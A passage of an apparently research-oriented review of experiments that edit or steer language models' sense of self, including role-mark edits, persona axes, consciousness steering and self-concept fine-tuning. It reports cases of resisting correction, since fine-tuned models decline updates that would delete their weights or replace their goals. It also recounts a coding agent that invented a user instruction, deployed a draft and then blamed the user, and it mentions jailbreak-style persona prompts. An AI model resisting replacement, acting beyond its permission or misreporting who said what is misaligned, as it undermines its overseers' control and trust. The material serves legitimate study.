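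*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) came closer to removing the first person altogether. Its system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 banned "I", "we", "my", "our" and "let's", along with apologies, hedges and pleasantries. First-person wording fell from 735 matches in 390 comparison conversations about software to one match in the 390 that used the prompt. Prompts can evidently remove these words from a larger model's answers, even though a similar request failed with the small distilled models. The answers were also 49% shorter, but Miller did not measure whether they were correct or complete. The prompt also told the model that it had no identity, preferences or feelings, so it may have changed the model's self-concept as well as its wording. Using only the pronoun rule on programming tasks with automatic tests would be an easy way to find out what the first person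 contributes.

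## Removing the internal mark that a message is the model's own

A model that cannot write "I" can still treat an earlier reply as its own. One response, for example, referred to "the initial answer given by the assistant". The self-index is the internal mark that distinguishes such a reply from other people's messages. Li and colleagues looked for a self-index in 25 open-weight models and edited it in six of them. They also asked the edited models who had written a message, which checks whether the edit worked.

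### Measuring the mark

The experiment used 150 plain descriptions, for example of a ledger page with three entries. None contained "I", "you" or an instruction, and the models under test had not written them. Each text opened a conversation as an Assistant message, a User message or a System message, and Li and colleagues compared the activations for the three versions at every layer. If *D_AU* is the distance between the Assistant and User versions, and likewise for the other pairs, the distance ratio for the Assistant version is

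*R_A* = *D_US* / ((*D_AU* + *D_AS*) / 2).

The ratio is small when the User and System versions are close together and the Assistant version is far from both. The User and System roles have ratios of the same form. For example, if *D_US* is 2 and the other two distances are 8, the Assistant's ratio is 0.25 and the others are 1.6. A layer carries the self-index if the Assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three for at least 80% of 75 test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network carries it.

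The Assistant's ratio is smallest exactly when *D_US* is the shortest of the three distances, so a model can meet the rule however small the mark is. One version will nearly always differ most from the other two, and by chance it would be the Assistant's in about a third of models. Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, which alone is only modest evidence that models treat their own role specially.

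Better evidence comes from checking whether the models that recognise their own messages also have the mark. Li and colleagues asked each model "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered the answers "you", "the user" and "the system". Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would have a self-index is (13 choose 7) / (25 choose 7), or about 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two gpt-oss models and two from the Qwen3.8 family, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

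The models counted as having "recognised" their own messages also varied widely in how well they did so. A model qualified if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave that answer with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others. LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B qualified with 17% for its own messages and 5% for other people's.

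The templates of all seven models add more than a role name to an earlier Assistant message, such as an empty block where written reasoning would go. When Li and colleagues left out that block for Qwen3.8-27B in its mode without written reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. The gpt-oss models depended less on their extra formatting. With those tokens hidden from the rest of the conversation, gpt-oss-120b still identified 94% of its messages as its own, compared with 97% before. Real replies carry the same formatting, so the mark is still useful to the model, but in Qwen's case it may reflect a reply's layout more than any notion of a speaker.

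Conversations also rarely open with an Assistant message. When the text answered a user's request, 13 of 17 models had a self-index and five recognised their own messages. One of those five, Google's Gemma-4-31B, has a template that adds no extra formatting and had no self-index in the first test. A model that seems to lack the mark in one kind of conversation can therefore have it in another.

### Swapping the mark

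To edit the self-index, Li and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran 75 other texts through the model, once as Assistant messages and once as User messages, and recorded the activations at each layer and token position.
2. They subtracted one set from the other and found the eight directions per layer that accounted for most of the difference.
3. They took a test text in an Assistant message and measured where the User version of the same text lay along those directions.
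4. They moved the Assistant version to the User version's position along the eight directions and left everything else unchanged.

With *x* as the activation to edit, *y* as the activation for the same token in the other role, and *b*₁ to *b*₈ as the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, the edit is

*x* → *x* + Σ ((*y* − *x*)·*b_k*) *b_k*.

For a single direction *b* = (1, 0), with *x* = (3, 4) and *y* = (1, 9), replacing *x*'s component along *b* with *y*'s gives (1, 4), whereas ablating that component would give (0, 4).

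Li and colleagues call this edit removal, although it replaces the model's mark with the user's. The reverse edit, installation, gives a User message the Assistant version's values. They tested both edits in seven configurations, each consisting of one model in one mode. The table shows how often each configuration answered "you" without an edit, and how much of the gap between User and Assistant messages each edit closed. At 100%, the model answers as it would for the other role.

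| Configuration | "You" for own message | "You" for User message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation | Gap closed by removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
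| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

After the mark was removed, no configuration identified more than 7% of its own messages as its own. Installing the mark in the user's messages was less reliable. It led gpt-oss-120b to identify about half of them as its own but hardly affected GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from Zhipu AI. Perhaps a model identifies a message as its own only when several signs are present, so removing one is enough to prevent this.

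The random-direction control swaps eight directions, as the real edit does, but it moves the activations much less because most of the difference between the two versions lies along the fitted directions. A second control, run in the Qwen and gpt-oss configurations, helps with this. When Li and colleagues exchanged the values of User and System messages, the rate of "you" rose by at most ten points. A claim of authorship therefore seems to need the Assistant's own values, not just any change of role.

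### Finding a number and multiplying two numbers

Li and colleagues gave the edited models two problems whose answers don't depend on who wrote the message. The models had to give the last number in the message and, in a separate problem unrelated to the message, multiply two numbers between 13 and 97.

Xiaomi's MiMo model had the lowest accuracy in any condition, 93%, when finding the last number in an unedited User message. With the edits, every configuration scored at least 96% on finding the number and at least 99% on multiplication.

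Each score rests on 75 questions, so 93% means 70 correct answers. The 95% Wilson interval for that score is 85% to 97%. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 95%. The multiplication result is stronger when pooled, because the seven configurations together made one mistake in 1,050 edited trials. The edit is therefore unlikely to lower average accuracy on similar problems by more than about one percentage point.

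The result is still weak evidence about reasoning. The scores were too close to 100% for the experiment to detect a benefit from suppression. A model multiplying two numbers also has few earlier steps to check, so none of the three hypotheses predicts a large drop in accuracy.

Li and colleagues also didn't edit the activations for the tokens the model generated, which were the most important ones to test. They changed only the activations for the earlier message, the template tokens after it and the question, so when a model wrote out its reasoning, that text kept its usual marks. The experiment therefore shows that a model can multiply after the mark is removed from an irrelevant earlier message, but not how it would reason if it couldn't tell that the reasoning was its own.

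The mark does change the model's next-token predictions as it reads the message, and removing it eliminated 74% to 94% of that change across the seven configurations. But a shift in probabilities does not necessarily change the answer, particularly when the model already gives that answer a probability close to 1.

A better test would use problems on which authorship already seems to affect accuracy, such as those in *Self-Correction Bench*. The blind spot measured in that study also appears in closed models, with a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An experiment could replace the model's mark on its faulty step with the user's mark, without moving the step to the user's message. This would separate the effect of authorship from that of position, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

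Their comparison with GPQA scores provides little evidence about whether removing the mark affects reasoning. The correlation between score and level of self (neither property, a self-index only, or both a self-index and recognition) was 0.07, but with only 16 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.55, which includes fairly strong correlations in either direction. The models also differ in size, training and much else, so even a precise zero would not show the effect of removing the mark from one of them.

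### A game that depends on who spoke

The third problem did depend on authorship, although nobody asked the model who wrote what. The System message describes a game in which a setter thinks of a number and a guesser tries to find it. A later message reads, for example, "I'm the setter for this game." If this is an Assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is a User message, the model should guess a number.

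Li and colleagues used two system prompts that differed by one sentence. They analysed a configuration only if it played correctly without edits in eight trial games and answered a control question. Nine combinations of configuration and prompt passed. In all nine, the model always acted as the setter when the announcement was its own and never when it was the user's. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter.

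| Configuration | Prompt | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | first | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no written reasoning | second | 0 | +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written reasoning | first | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written reasoning | second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | first | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | second | −100 | +20 |
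| GLM-5.3-Flash | first | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | second | 0 | +66 |

Of the 18 effects, 13 are in the predicted direction and five are zero. Several of the 13 are small, but edits along random directions changed the share by at most two points. The strangest result is that, after the removal, Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning almost never reported having written a message but still played as the setter in every game. It must have used some other information to choose its move. The edit leaves the role header unchanged, so the model may have connected "I'm the setter" directly with the header.

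Removing the self-index turned gpt-oss-120b's correct move into a wrong one in all 100 games. The self-index was clearly useful here, as the hypothesis that the self supports reasoning would predict. But the model seems to have reasoned well from a false premise. The edit made the announcement look like the user's, and if the user is the setter, guessing is the right move. Swapping two names in a word problem would also produce wrong answers without making the model worse at solving word problems.

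### Recognising text by its style

Removing the role mark may not hide authorship from a model in ordinary use, because the model can also recognise its own writing style. The self-index experiments excluded this cue by using neutral texts.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that edited something closer to style. It compared the model's activations for its own texts with those for texts by people, using 290 pairs in which the model had correctly judged the authorship of both texts. The difference gave a direction in the model's activations. Adding this direction could make the model claim to have written a news passage about election lawsuits. Removing it reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%, and didn't change its answers to simple unrelated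 questions. Those questions were used to rule out a general tendency to say yes, so they are even weaker evidence about reasoning than the multiplications.

This style seems to belong to the Assistant persona more than to the network. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 85% to 88% for summaries it had written as the Assistant, but only 5% for those it had written as a pirate. Style and message role can also act together. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that the same model was less uncertain about the next token when it read its own text, and even less uncertain when that text was in an Assistant message.

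A researcher who wanted a model to treat its own essay as a stranger's would therefore have to address both the role mark and the style. If the researcher changed only the role mark and the model still favoured its essay, the style could be the reason.

### Losing track of who said what

An agent can do harm when it confuses its own words with the user's. The developer Gareth Dwyer gives an example in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, a post about Anthropic's coding agent. Dwyer asked the agent to list the five worst typos in a draft article. It did so, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that the message had come from Dwyer.

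In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argues that this differs from hallucination and from giving an agent too many permissions. That seems right, but the fault may not lie in the model. If the surrounding software stored the agent's words in a User message, the model read the conversation correctly. The self-index failed only if the header was right and the model ignored it.

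Controlled experiments show that even unedited models can be poor at recognizing their own words. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six Gemma and Llama models the first word of a pair and either supplied the second word or had the model invent it. When asked immediately, the models always identified the words they had invented. When asked only after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly identified the source of 47.6% of the invented words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, an average of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

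Part of the difference between the two kinds of word comes from a tendency to answer "supplied". One Gemma model, when it received no feedback, gave that answer for every invented word in 376 of 400 runs. The task also requires more information than a self-index can provide. The models had to repeat each supplied word, so both kinds of word appeared in Assistant messages. To answer correctly, a model had to remember whether the user had written the word first.

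In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) produced a stronger confusion by linking two copies of the same model. Each copy read a card that assigned it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge. Xu then let one copy read its partner's key-value cache, which holds the vectors a model stores to look back at text it has already processed.

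When the cache occupied the same token positions as the receiver's own text, the receiver gave the partner's surcharge in every answer. It also gave the partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers, in both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Placing the cache before the receiver's text cut these errors to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama, and they did not occur when the partner sent a signed text message instead.

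The confusion affected how the receiver explained its choices. In one example, a Qwen copy had chosen a plan for its reliability, but when the partner's cache counted double, it wrote that it had chosen a different plan because speed mattered most to it. Xu had picked this setting because it kept Qwen's accuracy on general-knowledge questions within five points of normal, so testing only its factual knowledge would have missed most of the problem.

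However, Xu did not measure or edit the self-index, and the confusion was not limited to the self. When the two cards disagreed about a bystander's priority, the receiver gave the version on the partner's card about half the time. The models had lost track of which card each line came from, including the line about their own priority. A missing self-index would be a narrower fault, since it could make a model misattribute its own messages while still keeping two other people's messages apart.

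### A direction for self-examination

A model can also write about its own processing, which is different from marking a message as its own. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) reports a direction in Llama 3.1 for this kind of self-examination. The method compares the model's activations for the word "glint" in two contexts. In one, the prompt tells the model to examine its processing and report any "glints". In the other, the model describes light glinting off a lake at sunrise.

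The two prompts differ in topic as well as in whether the model is writing about itself, so the direction could represent computation as opposed to scenery. One result is slight evidence for this. When Dadfar tested the direction on 40 new prompts, the only one that fell between the two groups was about computer processor architecture, and its answers often used the word "processing".

Adding the direction made the 70-billion-parameter model use more introspective vocabulary, such as "pulse" and "shimmer". Dadfar also argues that these words track what is happening inside the model. Across 50 runs, the number of words like "loop" correlated at 0.44 with how similar in size the activations were from one token to the next. But "pull", a word from the instructions, correlated at 0.40. In 25 runs about subjects like roller coasters, the correlation for words like "loop" was only 0.05, though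 with so few runs the difference from 0.44 could be chance (p ≈ 0.10).

Subtracting the direction, the edit that tests suppression, did not reduce introspection in the 8-billion-parameter model. It made the text incoherent and full of invented terms, so lower accuracy would have been weak evidence that reasoning depends on self-representation. Dadfar also added the direction while the model wrote code, a recipe and an explanation of photosynthesis, but counted only the introspective words in the output and did not check whether the code worked.

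## Steering the persona and beliefs about being conscious

Swapping the self-index changes whether a model treats a message as its own, but the model still speaks as the same Assistant. To change the character, researchers need a direction that separates the Assistant from the other characters the model can play. Lu and colleagues found such a direction in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and named it the Assistant Axis.

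### One direction from 275 characters

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. They combined five system prompts for each role with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether the model stayed fully in character in each response, took on some of the character while still calling itself an AI, or ignored the role. For each role with at least ten usable responses of one kind, the researchers averaged the activations over those responses to get a vector for the role.

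They then found that, in all three models, these vectors differ mainly along a scale from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to sober ones, such as an evaluator or a consultant. Each role's position on this scale was similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92, and the default Assistant was almost at the sober end.

The Assistant Axis is the difference of means between the default Assistant and the fully played roles, computed separately at each layer. It points in nearly the same direction as the main difference between the roles, but it mixes identity with manner. Traits like "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the Assistant end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" lie towards the other. Even base models, when steered towards the Assistant end, more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or a consultant. Moving a chat model along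 the axis therefore changes how sober and helpful it sounds as well as the identity it adopts.

### Moving away from the Assistant

To test the axis, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that models usually play while still identifying as an AI. They added multiples of the axis at a middle layer and asked questions like "What is your name?" When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and its maker's. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering it called itself C-17 and described praying to "the god of the code". Llama took on new identities most readily, about half of them human, while Gemma tended toward nonhuman ones.

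These answers are a good manipulation check, but they show that the edit gave the model a different persona instead of leaving it with none. Alex Carter has a name, a career and a past, which is arguably more of a self than the Assistant has. The self-index may also be unaffected. Steering away from the Assistant can therefore show whether reasoning depends on this particular character, but not whether it depends on having a character at all.

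Lu and colleagues report no scores on reasoning benchmarks for models steered away from the Assistant. They tested steering on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer, and steering away made them slightly more common. Output quality fell at high steering strengths, but this is hard to attribute to the lost persona. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) found that strong steering can disrupt mathematics even along random directions. A test on algebra would best use the moderate strengths, at which Qwen became Alex Carter but still wrote sensibly.

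A new character may also use many of the same internal mechanisms as the old one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction that predicted which tasks it preferred as the Assistant. They then prompted the model to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The direction, found using only the Assistant's choices, still predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. When the researchers steered the model by adding the direction to one task's description and subtracting it from the other's, the chance that a character chose the favoured task went from about 5% at one extreme to about 95% at the other.

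The sharing is only partial, since directions fitted to one character predicted that character best. Even so, if a model's preferences bias its judgement, giving it a new persona could change those preferences without removing the mechanism that produces the bias.

Controls are harder to choose for a persona than for a narrower property, because many edits change the persona a little. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a model chose between two options without mentioning itself, but when steered, it began its answer with "As a helpful and concise assistant". *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds an axis much like that of Lu and colleagues, has a partial solution. It estimates how far a random edit would move the model along the axis, given how closely the edit already points in that direction, and uses this estimate as the baseline for the edit of interest.

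### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues wanted to keep models from leaving the Assistant persona by accident. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to this persona when they helped with code or writing. They drifted from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own consciousness, and some then encouraged delusions or social isolation.

Their remedy is activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum. With *h* as the activation at some layer, *v* as the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and *τ* as the minimum, the edit is

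*h* → *h* − min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0) *v*.

If *h* already extends at least *τ* along the axis, the second term is zero and *h* doesn't change. Otherwise the edit raises *h*'s component along the axis to *τ*. For example, with *v* = (1, 0) and *τ* = 5, the edit changes the activation (3, 4) to (5, 4) but leaves (6, 4) as it is, whereas ordinary steering would change both.

The researchers used values from 912,000 earlier responses to set *τ* close to the default Assistant's average. They capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. This cut harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60%.

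Lu and colleagues measured capability with 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K, and tests of instruction following and emotional intelligence. Capping did not lower overall performance, and some settings slightly raised scores on some tests. However, they compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on these same tests and reported the best, so some of the small gains may be luck.

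The result also provides little evidence about suppression, because capping strengthens the persona. On arithmetic and academic questions, a model is probably already near the Assistant end, so the cap would have little effect. A model can evidently reason well while held in the Assistant persona, but none of the three hypotheses predicted otherwise for neutral problems.

### Making a model claim to be conscious

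Researchers can also change what a model believes about itself while keeping its usual character. Kim, Street and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B in a Google-led study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). A claim to be conscious is closest to the self-concept, although it is more about what "I" is like than what "I" refers to.

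The researchers used 3,096 questions paired with answers in which a model either affirms or denies having experiences, and set aside 624 pairs for testing. From the remaining pairs, they computed the consciousness vector as the difference of means between the affirming and denying pairs, scaled to length one. They added a multiple of this vector at one layer and at every token while the model wrote its answers.

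Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so the multiple had to vary too: 2.5 for Llama, 32 for the smaller Gemma and 144 for the larger one. Kim and colleagues tried many layers, token positions and multiples, and kept a setting only if it met these conditions:

- The vector told affirming from denying pairs in the test set with at least 95% accuracy.
- Adding it raised the model's ratings of its own mind by between 2 and 7 points on a scale from 0 to 10.
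- The model's accuracy on MMLU stayed within four percentage points of normal.

The ratings came from asking each model whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent and a person, and whether it had a soul. The average across the three models rose from 2.17 to 7.04. The researchers had selected settings that raised the ratings, so the increase confirms that the manipulation worked but is not a discovery in itself. There were also large differences between the models. The table gives each model's average over the five questions, calculated from the supplement, whose figures are slightly lower than the pooled ones.

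| Model | Unmodified | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 5.9 |

### Animals, God and television sets

The steering changed much more than the models' view of themselves. Kim and colleagues asked the models to what extent various things have minds, intentions, emotions and similar attributes, and compared their answers with those of 500 people in the United States. The people did not rate humans or the model itself.

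| Thing rated (0–10) | Unmodified | Steered | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Cars, computers and other technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | – |

Religious and supernatural beliefs also rose. Belief in God went from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and belief in things like ghosts, astrology and vampires went from 1.20 to 2.11 on a scale from 0 to 3. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models' answers on whether there is life after death moved from −0.73 to +0.53, close to the human average of +0.61. Across 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, the steered models' answers were distributed more like Americans' answers.

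Kim and colleagues conclude that discouraging models from claiming consciousness has also made them underrate animal minds and religious belief. The result for animals is consistent with this, since the unmodified models rated animals well below the human average. But for chatbots, technology and natural things, the unmodified models' ratings already agreed with people's, and steering moved them more than four points away.

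A simpler explanation is that the vector raises ratings whatever the question is about. After steering, every average in the table lies between 6.8 and 7.6, so the models attributed nearly as much mind to technology as to humans. Ratings of humans may have stayed the same only because they started at 7. The survey doesn't rule this out, because a general lean towards positive answers would also increase belief in God and optimism. Asking the steered models to rate physical properties would be a good check. Kim and colleagues wrote such questions for another analysis, including one about a robot's durability, but they do not report how steering affected the answers.

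The vector also doesn't seem specific to the self. The models rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general, both before and after steering. The vector could represent a general view about machines, or about minds, that the model also applies to itself.

### The unmodified model as the suppressed condition

Most experiments on suppression remove something from a normal model. Kim and colleagues instead used steering to restore what they say safety training had suppressed, the models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves. On this account, the unmodified model is the suppressed condition, so any loss of accuracy from steering would suggest that suppression helps accuracy.

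The evidence that training did this is indirect. In Llama, the consciousness vector became slightly more opposed to a direction for refusing harmful requests, with the average angle between them rising from 94° before instruction tuning to 100° after it. Kim and colleagues did not report how Llama rated its own mind before instruction tuning, which would have been a more direct comparison. The unmodified Llama also seems much less suppressed than the larger Gemma, since its average self-rating was 4.7 and Gemma answered almost every question about itself with zero.

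The researchers tested accuracy on MMLU and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In one theory-of-mind test, MoToMQA, the model judges whether statements about the characters in a short story are true. The other, HI-ToM, uses stories in which several people move objects and tell one another where the objects are, sometimes in private. For comparison, the researchers also used factual questions about the MoToMQA stories. The supplement gives these results for steering, pooled over the three models.

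| Test | Unmodified accuracy | Change with steering (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | 78.6% | −4.29 | −11.41 to +2.83 |
| HI-ToM | 40.5% | −6.83 | −10.14 to −3.53 |
| MMLU | 64.1% | −2.11 | −4.46 to +0.23 |
| MoToMQA, factual questions | 87.6% | −0.48 | −4.84 to +3.89 |

The loss on HI-ToM, a theory-of-mind test, is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), although according to the abstract the changes in belief came without any loss in theory of mind. Scores on the other tests all fell too, but not by statistically significant amounts. In a separate condition that ablated a direction associated with refusals, the models also attributed more mind to themselves, but their MMLU accuracy changed by 0.00 points and neither theory-of-mind score changed significantly.

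The suppressed models scored higher than the restored ones on HI-ToM's questions about other people's beliefs. General damage from steering seems a more likely explanation than the hypothesis that the self distorts judgement, because that hypothesis predicts little change on neutral problems, and HI-ToM questions are neutral in this report's sense. Kim and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept MMLU within four points of normal, so their method allowed for some damage, and steering may disrupt keeping track of who told whom about the grapes more easily than recalling a fact. Adding random vectors of the same size and repeating HI-ToM would test this, but they don't report such a control.

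These figures also come from models that chose an answer directly, without written reasoning, so a model's beliefs about itself would have had little chance to affect the steps of an argument.

Kim and colleagues also report a contrary finding. When they began the study, all the models they examined did worse on theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, but this changed with each new release. They call the improvement an engineering accomplishment. This is the most direct statement in these experiments that suppressing a self-representation harmed reasoning, but they do not name the earlier models, describe how they suppressed the claims or give any scores. If the effect was real and later disappeared, it came from how developers had trained those models, and suppression does not have to cause it.

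### Steering towards ways of reasoning

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, use "persona" for something narrower than a character. They turned each problem-solving phase in a psychological theory into a persona: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. To find the planner's direction, for instance, they compared a model told to respond like a strategic planner with one told not to plan.

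The researchers measured how strongly four models' activations pointed along each direction as the models worked through MMLU-Pro questions, then looked for the patterns that best predicted a correct answer. In a distilled DeepSeek model, correct answers were more likely when the interpreter was strong in the first paragraph and less likely when the monitor was still strong at the end. For each model, the researchers took the five most predictive combinations of persona and paragraph, adding the direction where it had predicted right answers and subtracting it where it had predicted wrong ones. They tested this steering on 504 new questions.

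| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Three models improved, but the first two gains amount to only about four and eleven questions, and Herrmann and colleagues give no estimates of significance. Phi-4-reasoning lost about 73 questions, far too many to be due to chance. Its steering setting was the strongest of the five the researchers tried, and they had tuned the settings mostly on other personas, including "creativity" and "agreeableness". The steering may have been too strong for this model.

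The gains may have little to do with personas. Projections onto random directions predicted correct answers about as well as projections onto the persona directions, and the researchers did not try steering along random directions. They also set a limit of 3,072 tokens, and in one example, steering the DeepSeek model towards the arbiter made it commit to a solution and stop. Some of the gains may therefore come from shorter reasoning, as with the bans on self-talk.

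Even a reliable gain would be weak evidence about the effect of suppressing the self, because a model can plan or verify in any character. The monitor comes closest to a self-representation, since it tracks the model's own progress and confusion. It is linked with wrong answers, but hard questions could explain both, so the link may not mean that self-monitoring harms reasoning. Hard questions could also explain why words like "wait" are linked with wrong answers.

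### Steering a model's opinion of its own ability

A model's estimate of its own ability seems more likely to affect how it reasons. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that edited the self-index, studied this estimate in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. It was one of six internal states they call metacognitive, meaning that the states concern the model's own thinking and situation. The others include the model's awareness of being tested and the effort it puts in.

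To steer self-assessed capability, the researchers put one of two sentences before each arithmetic problem. One described the model as a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other as a small model that often made mistakes. They trained a simple classifier to identify from the model's activations which sentence was in the prompt. The classifier's weights gave a direction, which they added to the activations to steer the model towards the expert description or subtracted to steer it towards the small-model one. They then tested the steered models on GSM8K problems without either sentence.

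| Model | Problems | Pushed down | Unsteered | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 200 | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 88% | 88% | 81% |

The paper's introduction reports that enhancing self-assessed capability raised accuracy from 25% to 44%. This compares two steered versions of the 14B model: it solved four of 16 problems when its self-assessment was pushed down and seven when it was pushed up. Without steering, it solved six. The 30B model solved 14 problems unsteered, 14 when pushed down and 13 when pushed up. Differences this small are within the noise, since the 30B model's unsteered accuracy ranged from 81% to 94% across the tests of the six states.

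The low scores of the 14B model are suspicious too. Its responses averaged about 150 words, and it solved only six of 16 school problems without steering. Li, Bai and colleagues mention that a 256-token limit made the results of an earlier 30B run misleading, so they repeated it with a limit of 4,096. They don't say that they repeated the 14B run. If that run kept the short limit, the steering may have affected how often the model reached an answer before the limit rather than how well it reasoned.

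The smallest model was tested on a more reasonable number of problems, 200, and its accuracy rose slightly from each condition to the next. But the drop from 16% to 14% when the researchers pushed its self-assessment down is a difference of only about four problems. That result is compatible with an effect of several percentage points in either direction.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two sentences differ in persona as well as ability, because a "mathematical expert with years of experience" sounds like a person, while "a small model" is a language model. The expert sentence may also evoke a textbook style. When steered upward along this direction, the 14B model used more mathematical notation and hedged less, which could result from either a change in style or the model representing itself as more capable.

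Pushing the direction down makes the model represent itself as less capable, so it doesn't suppress the self-representation in the sense of weakening it. A model that represents itself as error-prone still represents itself, and may do so more than a model that solves the problem without representing its own ability at all.

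## Training a model to describe itself differently

Unlike steering, fine-tuning can give a model a lasting new self-description. Researchers can also teach the description in ordinary sentences, without first finding a direction in the model's activations that represents it.

A model's self-description may have little to do with the particular model giving it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found in nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific. Fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour improved its self-descriptions only narrowly and changed the behaviour the model was supposed to describe. An experiment that trains a model to describe itself differently therefore has to show that the training changed more than the model's answers to questions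 about identity.

### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

For each of their five self-concepts, Hao and Ho wrote down what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, which changes that self survives and what ends it. A self defined as the model's weights, for example, becomes a different individual if the weights change. One defined as the running process ends with that process, even if another process replays the same conversation exactly.

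Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions by hand, and Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each one 11 times, for a total of 1,200. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the answers for each self-concept. Hao and Ho taught each of the five self-concepts to five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, which produced 25 variants.

In the main test, the prompt gives the model the job of checking records for a service and describes a proposed update that would replace its parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets of parameters meet the team's requirements, and the model has to approve or decline the update. In four similar scenarios, the proposal would instead end the running process, retire the model family, replace the model's goal, or replace its preferences. The table gives the share of proposals declined, averaged across models.

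| Self-concept taught | Delete the weights | End the process | Retire the family | Replace the goal | Replace the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
| Weights | 71% | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Running process | 59% | 62% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Model family | 5% | 3% | 82% | 33% | 41% |
| Goal | 11% | 4% | 38% | 69% | 64% |
| Preferences | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | 91% |

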